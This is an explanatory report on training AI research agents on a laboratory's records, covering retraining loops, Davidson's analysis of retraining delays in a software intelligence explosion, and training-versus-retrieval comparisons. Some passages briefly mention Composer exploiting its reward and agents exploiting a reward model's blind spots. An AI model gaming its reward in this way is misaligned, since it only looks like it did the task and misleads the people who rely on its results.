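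The longest delay in research may come from the experiments. Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit because most interactions are short. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer. An AI laboratory already works on longer timescales. Its training run failed on the third day, and it may take weeks to find out whether the comparison without the faulty file gives a reliable answer. Retraining the agent every hour would not produce that answer any sooner.

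### When a new base model arrives

Every specialised model starts from a base model, and a better base model eventually appears. The laboratory can't simply add the weight changes from its earlier training to the new model, whose weights store information differently. It can keep its archive, expanded texts, practice tasks and tests, but it has to repeat the training, perhaps with the old specialised model as a teacher.

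For Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team compared possible base models partly by how well they predicted the company's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team continued pretraining the model on a large mixture of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. If Cursor had switched to another base model, it could have lost most of that gain until it repeated its own training.

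Cursor's own training took most of the computing behind Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, as saying that about a quarter of Composer 2's computing came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor's own training grew from about three times as much computing as the base to nearly six times. Much of that training went into general coding ability, so a laboratory that only wanted to add its records would have much less to repeat.

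Cursor kept the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5, which it released on 18 May 2026, about two months after Composer 2. Willison (2026) recorded the Composer 2 launch on his blog on 20 March. By the time Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor was already training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform, and a mobile app*, this model would use ten to twenty times as much computing as earlier Cursor models. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI describes as "trained alongside Cursor", followed less than four months after Composer 2. A laboratory that changed its base model every four months would have to repeat its specialised training three times a year.

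These dates also show that a company can run two loops at once. Cursor was improving Composer 1.5 with new checkpoints several times a day while taking months to prepare the next named version.

Unlike Cursor earlier, an AI laboratory trains its own base models and knows when the next one is due. It can therefore add its records while the new base is still in training, much as Google did with GfG. Kini and colleagues ruled out training a separate model from scratch because of the time and computing it would take. A laboratory already training a new base would need extra time and computing only for the added records.

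### Does retraining from scratch slow AI progress?

The time needed to train new base models also matters to the larger debate over whether AI progress could accelerate itself. If AI systems could do all the research needed to improve AI software, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress might speed up. Tom Davidson examines whether having to train a new model each time would prevent this acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note.

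Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software has to double before the pace of progress itself doubles. Davidson's central estimate is five, but he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole process to run twice as fast, training time also has to halve. A laboratory can halve it by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half as much computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. This raises the number of doublings needed from r to r + 1, so acceleration takes longer by a fraction 1/r. The delay is 20% for r = 5 and 100% for r = 1, so retraining has the largest effect in the scenarios where progress would otherwise be fastest.

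He then uses simple spreadsheet models of what happens after AI takes over AI research. In these models, progress accelerates until AI capability becomes infinite. That can't happen in reality, but the time it takes in the models, given in months, allows a comparison.

| Doublings needed to double the pace (r) | Without retraining | First training run takes 100 days | First training run takes 30 days |
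|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. These delays are much greater than the first calculation's 20% because the spreadsheets assume that automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The first calculation assumes that laboratories have been shortening their runs all along. Both assume that a laboratory can finish a training run faster by spreading it over more processors. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

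In early 2025, when Davidson wrote, a leading model took about three months to train. His analysis covers new, more capable models and leaves out most improvements to existing ones. He suggests that fine-tuning may improve a model without training a new base model. If so, a loop that fine-tunes the current model on a laboratory's records would avoid much of the delay he calculates.

The loop's speed would still depend on having something new to learn. Forethought's later *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that limits on data would slow such an explosion without stopping it. One objection it considers is that AI might need millions of examples of every job, which could take years to collect. A laboratory can shorten its training runs by using more processors, but it can add to its archive only as fast as it finishes experiments.

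### Hourly, weekly and quarterly loops

An hourly loop, with a new model version every two to six hours, could update habits that people react to often and immediately. The agent could learn to call a new tool correctly, ask fewer unnecessary questions or stop making a kind of edit that developers keep undoing. Cursor has shown that this is technically possible, but a single laboratory would probably have to run the same loop daily or less often to collect enough reactions. A cycle this short leaves no time to check facts. If the engineer's warning went straight from the chat thread into training, the model would learn her mistakes as quickly as her correct explanations.

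A weekly loop could update facts about current projects, such as changed tools, new conventions, known causes of failures and the results of short experiments. At 10 billion tokens a day, a week's records would take about 14,600 GPU-hours, or 15 hours on 1,000 GPUs. The laboratory might spend two days filtering and expanding the records, one day training the model and restoring its behaviour, and three days on tests and a limited trial. On average, the next round would begin three and a half days after the engineer's warning and the new model would be ready six days later, so the warning would reach the agents after nine or ten days. That is early enough for the agent that prepares the larger comparison a month later, but too late for anyone who uses file 23 the next morning. Neither Cursor nor Google has published a weekly loop like this, so the estimate is based on the individual steps.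 The round would take longer whenever a test found a fault.

A quarterly loop could switch to a new base model and train it on the whole archive, after correcting any records found to be wrong. The archive could include results from experiments that ran for weeks, and lessons that emerge only from comparing many runs. There would also be time for full post-training and longer tests. If a round took a month, the average record would reach the agents after about two and a half months, and the warning about the script would arrive too late for the larger comparison. But by then the laboratory might know whether the script's other files were faulty, and could train the new model on the confirmed answer.

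## Which parts of a lab's knowledge would the training capture, and which would it miss?

Retraining can teach a model only what left some trace in the laboratory's records, however fast the loop runs. Even the faulty-file example involves several kinds of knowledge, and some left much more of a trace than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | How the team's code usually loads a data file | Thousands of examples |
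| Single facts | The old script garbled file 17 | One or two sentences |
| Reasons | Why the code skips file 17 | A chat thread |
| Failed experiments nobody wrote up | The run that stopped on its third day | Settings and measurements, but no conclusion |
| Judgement | Seeing that the recipe wasn't worth another week | Nothing |

### Conventions, facts and reasons

Training should capture conventions best. The laboratory's code repeats the usual way of loading a data file thousands of times, across many programs, so nobody has to write extra versions of it for training. The GfG experiment fits this, since developers noticed the model's advantage in build rules and imports, which follow fixed local patterns.

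A model that has learned a convention may apply it even where somebody departed from it on purpose. The team's code loads every file except file 17. A model that has learned the team's habits well would assign a low probability to the line that skips that file, so training on the code alone could make an agent more likely to remove the line.

A fact that appears only once, such as the damage to file 17, probably won't last unless the laboratory expands it into many texts. Standing instructions are harder to capture. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) compares a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. The summariser processes thousands of documents and has many chances to learn from feedback, while the employee may receive an instruction once and have to follow it forever. Nobody can list all of an employee's tasks in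 advance, so nobody can write a test for each. The paper concludes that the future belongs to many narrow models, which would benefit O'Neill and Partridge's employer, Baseten, because it sells the infrastructure for running them. Their point about instructions still applies to a laboratory. If the engineer writes "ask me before using anything from that script", the archive may contain no example of anyone doing so. The laboratory could generate examples, but somebody would first have to notice that this one message, out of thousands, was meant to last.

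Reasons are often recorded in chat threads, which are hard to use because people write things like "same problem as Tuesday" and expect their colleagues to remember the problem. A language model that expands such a thread has to work out what each remark refers to, and it may guess wrong. The thread about file 17 is unusually easy to use because the engineer explained the fault in full sentences.

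### Experiments nobody wrote up

Researchers often drop a failed experiment without writing about it, but the computers still log its settings and measurements. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such logs are for predicting the results of new experiments. They collected 2,653 experiments, totaling 171,862 GPU-hours, from nine research settings, such as pretraining a small language model or making a finished model run faster. Each record gives the starting point, the change made to it, and how much better or worse the result was.

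The team showed Claude Opus 5 some of the records and asked it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. They scored the predictions by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across five settings, the average rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. When the model had to pick three experiments out of 16, the gap between the improvement from its best pick and the largest available improvement was 58% smaller on average with the records. In a longer test, an agent could run 24 experiments over several rounds, and the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with the records.

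The records evidently contain information that even a more capable model can't work out for itself. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one pretraining setting, the best scored 0.62 without the records and the worst scored 0.64 with them. Longer reasoning raised a model's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, but with the records it scored 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning effort.

The models in these tests read the records in their context windows, and Wang and colleagues hope to train models on such records later. The results therefore show that the logs are informative, but not that training would store that information in the weights. Their records are also tidier than a laboratory's usual logs, because each compares one well-defined change with a known starting point. A model that counted the crash in the faulty-file example as evidence against the recipe would be right about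 this recipe by accident, and would be just as likely to reject a good recipe that crashed for the same reason.

But the log also contains the recipe's measurements up to the third day, when it was behind the other two. An agent that knew how earlier runs with a similar gap had turned out might conclude that repeating this one would waste a week. It could reach the same decision that two people had made over lunch without knowing what they had agreed. So the laboratory can do without a record of some decisions if it has the evidence behind them and a model that can judge that evidence.

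### Old rules and new ones

Suppose the team changes the way it loads data files, and the archive holds 9,000 examples of the old way and 1,000 of the new. If nothing in the surrounding text shows which one applies, next-token training teaches the model to reproduce the proportions:

P(new way) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%.

Software that always picks the most probable token would then use the old way every time. The more often the records repeat a convention, the more easily the model learns it and the harder it is to replace.

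One remedy for outdated conventions is to date every training example. The model can then learn that the new convention is much more probable after the change, and the agent's prompt can include today's date. Another is to train only on the current code. That removes most examples of the old convention, but also the history of why the team abandoned it, which an agent needs when it comes across an old program. Documents and chat threads are a bigger problem than code, because a team that converts all its code to a new convention rarely goes back to correct old messages. GfG's published results don't show how often it follows rules that Google has since replaced.

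Methods that protect a model's existing abilities can also stop it from accepting a correction. O'Neill and Partridge discuss one called entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which reduces the influence of training tokens that contradict a confident prediction, since these cause the largest changes to the weights and much of the forgetting. The method multiplies each token's training loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, scaled from 0 to 1. If only two answers are possible and the model gives one a probability of 99%, the scaled entropy is about 0.08, so the loss on a correction is cut to about 8% of its normal value. This greatly reduces forgetting, but O'Neill and Partridge object that some confident predictions are out of date, such as the name of the American president after an election. The method would also protect an outdated warning about the old script's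 files.

Two records can also contradict each other and both be right, because they come from different projects. In several of the settings that Wang and colleagues studied, most experiments with changes similar to a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, had improved the results. A simple statistical method that looks up similar past experiments therefore predicted that the variant would also help in another setting, Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse without seeing any records. The laboratory therefore has to keep each result together with a description of the project it came from. Records with such descriptions raised Opus 5's score for ranking the Nanochat experiments from 0.57 to 0.71, even though they all came from other settings.

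The records don't show how some disagreements were resolved. For example, two researchers may argue in a thread about whether a result is real, then settle it in a meeting. The model may learn both positions and repeat whichever one fits the wording of the question. The filter step can't remove the rejected position unless somebody remembers which one it was.

### Meta's attempt to record unrecorded work

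A company can try to close such gaps by recording more. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded how its US employees used their computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train agents to use computers more like people do. In an internal announcement quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, Meta said its models were good at technical skills such as coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

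Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, according to Platformer. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that models learn best when they "watch very smart people work", according to Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data*.

Employees in the United States couldn't opt out on their work laptops, and more than 1,800 people signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta, which was preparing to lay off about a tenth of its workforce, would use the data to build their replacements. In June the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while they handled sensitive matters, but the opponents still wanted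 the programme scrapped.

Meta suspended the program later that month, after an engineer found that the collected data was accessible across the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the data filled 45,000 tables and included private conversations, performance information, and the full text of employees' prompts. According to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, but the first fix failed. The company said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly.

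In mid-September the programme was still suspended, according to Mathur. Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed, but had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that accounts of this conflict. There are therefore no results to show whether recordings like these can teach an agent what skilled people know.

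If a laboratory made similar recordings of the engineer, they would show which files she opened and in what order as she traced the fault. An agent could learn more about finding faults from that than from the one-line fix. The recordings would not show what she noticed on the screen or which explanations she considered and dropped. Decisions not to do something are even harder to capture, because nobody types or clicks anything when a team decides not to repeat a run.

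Recording can also change what people are willing to write. When Meta's employees raised concerns about the tool's access to Gmail, Bosworth suggested that they might avoid checking personal email on their work computers. Researchers who know that software is copying every keystroke may criticize a colleague's weak result bluntly only in conversation, although such criticism is among the things a laboratory would most like its agents to learn.

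### Judgement that investors could barely explain

A company can also ask skilled people to make decisions and then train a model on their answers. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published with Thinking Machines in June 2026, describes this being tried at a large hedge fund. Investors there read a constant stream of news and reports and quickly decide what matters. In one example, they treat an article about new tariffs on China as highly relevant to American markets and one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant, although both are about geopolitics and finance. They find such choices trivial to make but hard to explain.

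Bridgewater tested several models on six tasks of this kind. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy with a prompt that only stated the task. Instructions written by the investors raised accuracy to the mid-70s, partly because the investors reframed some of the tasks. For example, they added a category for articles that are relevant to finance but of little interest to a fund that follows whole economies, such as news of a small company's stock market launch. Automatic methods of improving the prompts did not raise accuracy further.

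Bridgewater first trained the model on labels bought from outside contractors. The model did badly, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Having investors check every label would have been too expensive, so Bridgewater ran the trained model on the same examples and sent the investors only those where its answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the example is hard or the label is wrong. This method would miss errors that the contractors made consistently, because the model would learn to reproduce them.

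Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, on the corrected examples using reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It replaced the teacher with the latest checkpoint only when accuracy on a separate set of examples reached a new high, which worked somewhat better than keeping the original model as the teacher throughout.

The trained model scored 84.7% on examples it had not seen, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies that frontier model as GPT-5.5. The trained model was also nearly 14 times cheaper to run. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the two companies ran the evaluation themselves and have a commercial interest in the result.

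The experiment suggests that a model can learn judgement that experts struggle to describe, at least when each decision is small, frequent and quick to check. It also suggests that the experts could describe more of their judgement than they had thought. Written instructions raised accuracy by roughly 25 points, while the trained model was only 6.5 points more accurate than the best prompted one. A laboratory might therefore give its agents much of its researchers' judgement by asking the researchers to write it down, and use training for the rest.

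Researchers make many small judgements of this kind, such as whether a bump in a graph needs investigating or which of ten new papers to read. A laboratory could collect these decisions and have senior staff review the contested ones. But Bridgewater's labels record what its investors think is relevant, and the model's score measures how often it agrees with them. Choosing between research ideas is different, because an experiment can show that the experts were wrong.

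### Can a model learn research judgement from results?

Experts are often wrong about which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs from language research, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Even a panel of the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the answers were scored, was right 60% of the time. Training a model to imitate these answers would have taught it almost nothing about which methods work better. The specialists may do better on their own projects, since here they judged short descriptions of other people's ideas and spent about nine minutes on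 each pair.

Wen and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers. They trained it to predict which idea in a pair had worked better and gave it a search tool that supplied summaries of earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. On the 45 pairs given to the specialists, the system scored 64.4%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models predict research results at least as well as frontier models.

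GPT-4.1 learned from bare results but gained nothing from reasons written afterwards. Wen and colleagues had the model explain its predictions, kept the explanations that led to correct answers, and trained it on these. Its accuracy was then 48%, no better than before training. The researchers suspect the explanations were poor because the model was close to guessing when it wrote them. A laboratory that has lost the reasons for its decisions should therefore be wary of having a model invent them, even when the laboratory knows how the decisions turned out.

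A system trained on published papers might learn only that each paper's new method usually beats the older ones. The team checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

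Choosing the better of two ideas is only part of research judgement. Researchers also have to decide what to ask, how much evidence is enough and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested these decisions using the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

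The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and proposed ideas close to those the authors had started with. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped good ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

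The agents also made poor use of criticism. A second copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the authors later raised, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. They added caveats to their claims when they should have rethought the experiments. Bridgewater's investors faced a similar problem in separating interesting news from merely relevant news. A laboratory could ask its researchers to mark the fatal objections in a review and train a model on their answers. This might help an agent decide when to start again, though nobody has tested it.

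Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and it plans to test newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The agents had no access to the records of a laboratory that had worked on similar questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on such records would have improved their judgement. It does show that agents can have engineering skill, which GfG's training improved, without good judgement.

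### Why examples of good research decisions are scarce

Researchers took an average of 103 hours to carry out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. At that rate, testing 6,000 new ideas would take about 620,000 hours, or more than 300 years of one person's working time. Wen and colleagues avoided this by using published papers, whose ideas other people had already tested.

Most of the experiments in a laboratory's archive are small. Those collected by Wang and colleagues took an average of 65 GPU-hours each, and their pretraining experiments used models with fewer than 200 million weights. A laboratory's most important decisions involve training runs that can last for months, and it makes only a few such decisions each year. Training a model on thousands of small experiments would help with these decisions only if the lessons carried over to larger runs, and knowing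 which small results will hold at a larger scale is one of the hardest judgements a laboratory's researchers make.

It can also take years to learn whether a decision to pursue a whole line of research was right. By then the laboratory may be using different models and methods, so the lesson can be out of date when it enters the training data.

Even a clear result doesn't reliably show whether the decision behind it was good. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a poor one can succeed through luck or unusually careful work. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

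Automatic collection introduces errors. When Wen and colleagues first checked their test examples, 11% had the wrong label, often because the program that read the papers had mistaken a measure where lower is better for one where higher is better. Four rounds of human checking reduced the rate to 2.5%. Such errors also matter in training data. Bridgewater (2026), studying how models learn to turn questions into database queries, concluded that errors in the standard training data had been the main limit on what the models learned.

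The archive also lacks final results for experiments that researchers abandoned. The two people at lunch expected the recipe to lose, so nobody finished the run or learned whether they were right. If researchers habitually abandon a certain kind of idea too early, a model trained on their archive will get little evidence against the habit. An agent rewarded for scoring well with that model might also exploit its blind spots, as Composer exploited its reward.

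A laboratory could collect better examples with modest extra work and computing time. The two people could have left one line in the run's log, recording the decision, the reason and a prediction to check later: "Not repeating this, the recipe was behind and we expect it to lose." The laboratory could also pick a few abandoned runs at random and finish them. Most would waste some computing time, but they would supply the missing results, and the researchers would learn how often they give up too soon.

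## When is training on the records better than letting the model read them?

If the two people at lunch had left that line in the run's log, an agent could have read it the same afternoon without any retraining. A laboratory can give its agents records as text by retrieval, by putting everything that might matter into a long context window, or by having agents write notes for later sessions.

Retrieval starts with an index. Software cuts the archive into passages and prepares them for searching. Lexical search, such as the standard method BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Semantic search turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and scores it by the angle between its vector d and the query's vector q:

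similarity = q · d / (|q| |d|).

A search for "corrupted data" can then find a message about garbled text. The software puts the best few passages before the question. In agentic retrieval, the agent chooses its own searches. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes this method as suited to large, frequently changing collections.

| | Training | Retrieval | Long context | Written notes |
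|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good after expansion, with some invented details | High if the search finds the right passage | High for what fits | Depends on what the agent wrote down |
| Freshness | Days to months | Minutes | Immediate | Next session |
| Citing a source | Unreliable | Can point to the passage | Can point to the passage | Only if the note has a link |
| Correction | Retrain, perhaps on thousands of texts | Edit the record | Edit the record | Edit the note |
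| Breadth of use | Every session, without a search | What the agent thinks to look for | Everything in the window | Usually one project |
| Cost | High at first, then very low | Low per use | High per use | Low per use |

An answer can cite a passage and still be wrong. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. Search is likely to return the wrong passage in a company archive. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a test archive of about 500,000 synthetic emails, chat messages, tickets and documents, and deliberately included misfiled documents, near-duplicates and contradictions. But a person who doubts the agent's answer can check the passage, and can correct a wrong record once for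 everybody.

### How many readings does one lesson cost?

Let P be the number of weights a model uses for each token and N the number of tokens in a record. Reading the record takes about 2PN operations and training on it once takes about 6PN, so one pass of training takes about as much computation as three readings. But a single pass over the original wording teaches the model very little, so the laboratory has to expand the text first, which adds to the computation.

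Training on a record expanded k times takes 6PkN operations, as many as 3k readings. A model of the same size needs another 2PkN to write the new text, for a total of about 4k readings. At the 350-fold expansion that Yang and colleagues used, writing the new text and training on it would take about as many operations as reading the engineer's chat thread 1,400 times.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often agents need the thread. Training breaks even in a week if 200 sessions a day would otherwise read the thread, but in 58 years if only two sessions a month would. If a new base model forces the laboratory to repeat the training every four months, agents would need to use the thread about 12 times a day for training to break even. Expanding a text only tenfold lowers the threshold to 40 readings in total, which many design documents would easily exceed.

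In practice, writing text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at BMW when OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $2.75 per million tokens read and $11 per million written. At that 4:1 ratio, the total is nearer 7k than 4k.

Very long texts shift the balance the other way. The figure of 2PN leaves out attention, the calculation by which each token draws on the ones before it. Attention adds a term that grows with the square of the length, which *UNREAL* (2026) includes in its operation counts:

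reading cost ≈ 2PN + 2LdN²,

where L is the number of attention layers and d their width. For a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term equals the first at about 107,000 tokens. Beyond that length, doubling the text more than triples the cost of reading it. Training escapes most of this because it can work on short pieces.

Retrieval also avoids the cost of reading the whole archive for every question, because the model reads only a few relevant passages. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) estimates that, at 1,000 questions a day, putting 10,000 facts into every prompt costs $141,000 a year, while retrieving the ten most relevant facts costs $456. Training therefore has to be cheaper than retrieval, which is much harder than being cheaper than reading the whole archive every time.

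### What caching changes

As a model reads, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Software can save these numbers in a KV cache and load them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the model doesn't have to read that text again. If a cached reading costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, training on the engineer's thread becomes cheaper only after 14,000 readings.

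Caching works best for text that stays at the start of every prompt, such as a project's notes, and less well for passages that a search returns in new combinations. It also works poorly when the lab retrains the model often, because the cached values depend on the model's weights and must be recomputed for every new checkpoint.

Cached text also takes up memory, and the model has to process it for every token it writes. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report in *Cartridges* that Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer a single question about a 128,000-token text, slightly more than an H100 holds. When they lengthened the context of the much smaller Llama 8B from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens, the amount of text one H100 could produce per second fell 77-fold.

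Short notes avoid much of this cost. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared keeping a whole conversation in a cached context with extracting its facts into a separate memory. Extraction cost more at first, but became cheaper at the 13th exchange with a 30,000-token history and at the ninth with a 500,000-token history.

### Direct comparisons

Kini and colleagues did not test GfG against retrieval, but several other teams have compared training and retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about American news more recent than their models' training data. They either trained the models on the relevant Wikipedia articles, with ten paraphrases of each passage, or let them search the articles.

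In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on private code from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging service WeChat. They used the same 120,000 C++ files as training data and as a search archive. The models then predicted the next line of code from the previous 20 lines, in 50,000 cases drawn from other files. The figures are percentages of correct answers and of exactly predicted lines.

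| Method | News questions, Mistral 7B | Next line of code, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 24.8 |
| Training | 58.8 | 44.2 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 53.8 |
| Training and retrieval | 83.0 | 57.4 |

Retrieval did better than training in both tests, though the news test predates the better expansion methods. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on EntiGraph's texts gave Llama 3 8B over 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave it, in a test where the search almost always found the right passage. When both models used retrieval, the trained model also did better than the original. So training can improve results with retrieval, but the news test shows that it can also make them worse.

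On Tencent's code, the quality of the search mattered more than the choice between searching and training. BM25, the simplest method, did best. One semantic method, CodeBERT, did slightly worse than no retrieval, and three of the five search methods did worse than training. Large codebases contain many similar functions, so a good search can often find a line that the model only has to adapt. When the team instead retrieved the definitions of functions that the code called, accuracy rose only to 27.0%.

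Training took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight GPUs, while BM25 needed two minutes to index the files. Once the models were in use, though, five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average prompt from about 250 tokens to 2,500 and cut the models' speed by 78%. Training also lowered the average score on one general programming test from 44.7% to 34.0%, whereas retrieval doesn't change the weights. When the archive grew from 90,000 to 120,000 files, retrieval gained more than two further points and training only about a third of a point.

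BMW's test used car manuals and internal tickets about vehicle faults. Retrieval was again more accurate than fine-tuning, and Sturm and colleagues also counted the cost of the people who use the answers. If G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it, H the cost of a person doing the work instead, S the chance that the answer is right, and R the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one, the expected cost of a correct answer is

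(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S)).

The team put V, the cost of checking an answer, at $0.10 and H, the cost of doing the work by hand, at $1. If users try again half the time and generation costs almost nothing, an answer costs about 22 cents when the system is right 80% of the time and 83 cents when it is right 20% of the time. Ten retrieved tickets add about one cent to a GPT-4o prompt, so retrieval more than covers its cost if it saves people some checking. On the fault tickets, GPT models without retrieval were wrong so often that using them could cost more than doing the work by hand. The test favours retrieval, though, because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single ticket or section, and the search only had to find that one.

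Two companies that sell AI models or software report the opposite result. Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026), who worked at IBM, describe their tests in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. IBM develops Granite, one of the two models they trained. They had the models complete pieces of code in two private codebases and counted the character edits needed to correct each suggestion. On function calls in a large database program, Granite's suggestions needed an average of 9,560 edits with retrieval and 45 after training.

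Most of that gap arose because the untrained model failed to stop at the right point and wrote thousands of characters. If only the best-fitting beginning of each suggestion counts, the figures are 82 and 42. Training still halved the work on function calls, which follow strict local conventions, but it did worse than retrieval on some other kinds of code. Some categories had only 13 or 14 test cases. The retrieval was also weak because it relied on a small general-purpose model for matching sentences. Wang, Gao and colleagues had asked for a single line, so their test didn't measure whether models stopped at the right point.

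The strongest result for training comes from C3 AI, which sells a platform with its own programming language. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 97 tasks that each involved filling in an empty function on that platform. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 11% after a single search of the documentation, not measurably better than with no documentation. As agents with tools, they solved 60 to 61% but took about two minutes per task. C3 AI's own fine-tuned model, with 27 billion weights, solved 74% and took under a second per task.

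This is a vendor's test on its own benchmark, and the lead over the agents amounts to about 13 tasks. The company doesn't report how its trained model would do with the same tools. Even so, the result is plausible. A programmer can't become fluent in an unfamiliar language by reading one page of its manual, and an agent that has to look up every construction works slowly. An agent using an AI laboratory's own training framework would have the same problem. But none of these tests covers experiment results or the reasons for decisions, which matter most for research.

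### Training a compact memory and leaving the model alone

Eyuboglu and colleagues propose something between reading a text and training on it. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small KV cache, called a cartridge, to stand in for the cache that the model would build by reading a whole text. The method works as follows:

1. Software cuts the text into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
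2. The model reads a piece and generates a question or request about it, then a reply. Five kinds of general instruction keep these exchanges varied.
3. Self-distillation trains the cartridge on these exchanges. The teacher has the piece in its context window, and the student has only the cartridge.

On texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of ordinary reading with 38.6 times less memory, and one GPU could serve answers 26.4 times faster. One cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook, nearly four times the length of the model's context window. As with training the weights, results depended on the wording of the training text. A cartridge trained on the raw text could recite it almost perfectly but did badly on most other kinds of question.

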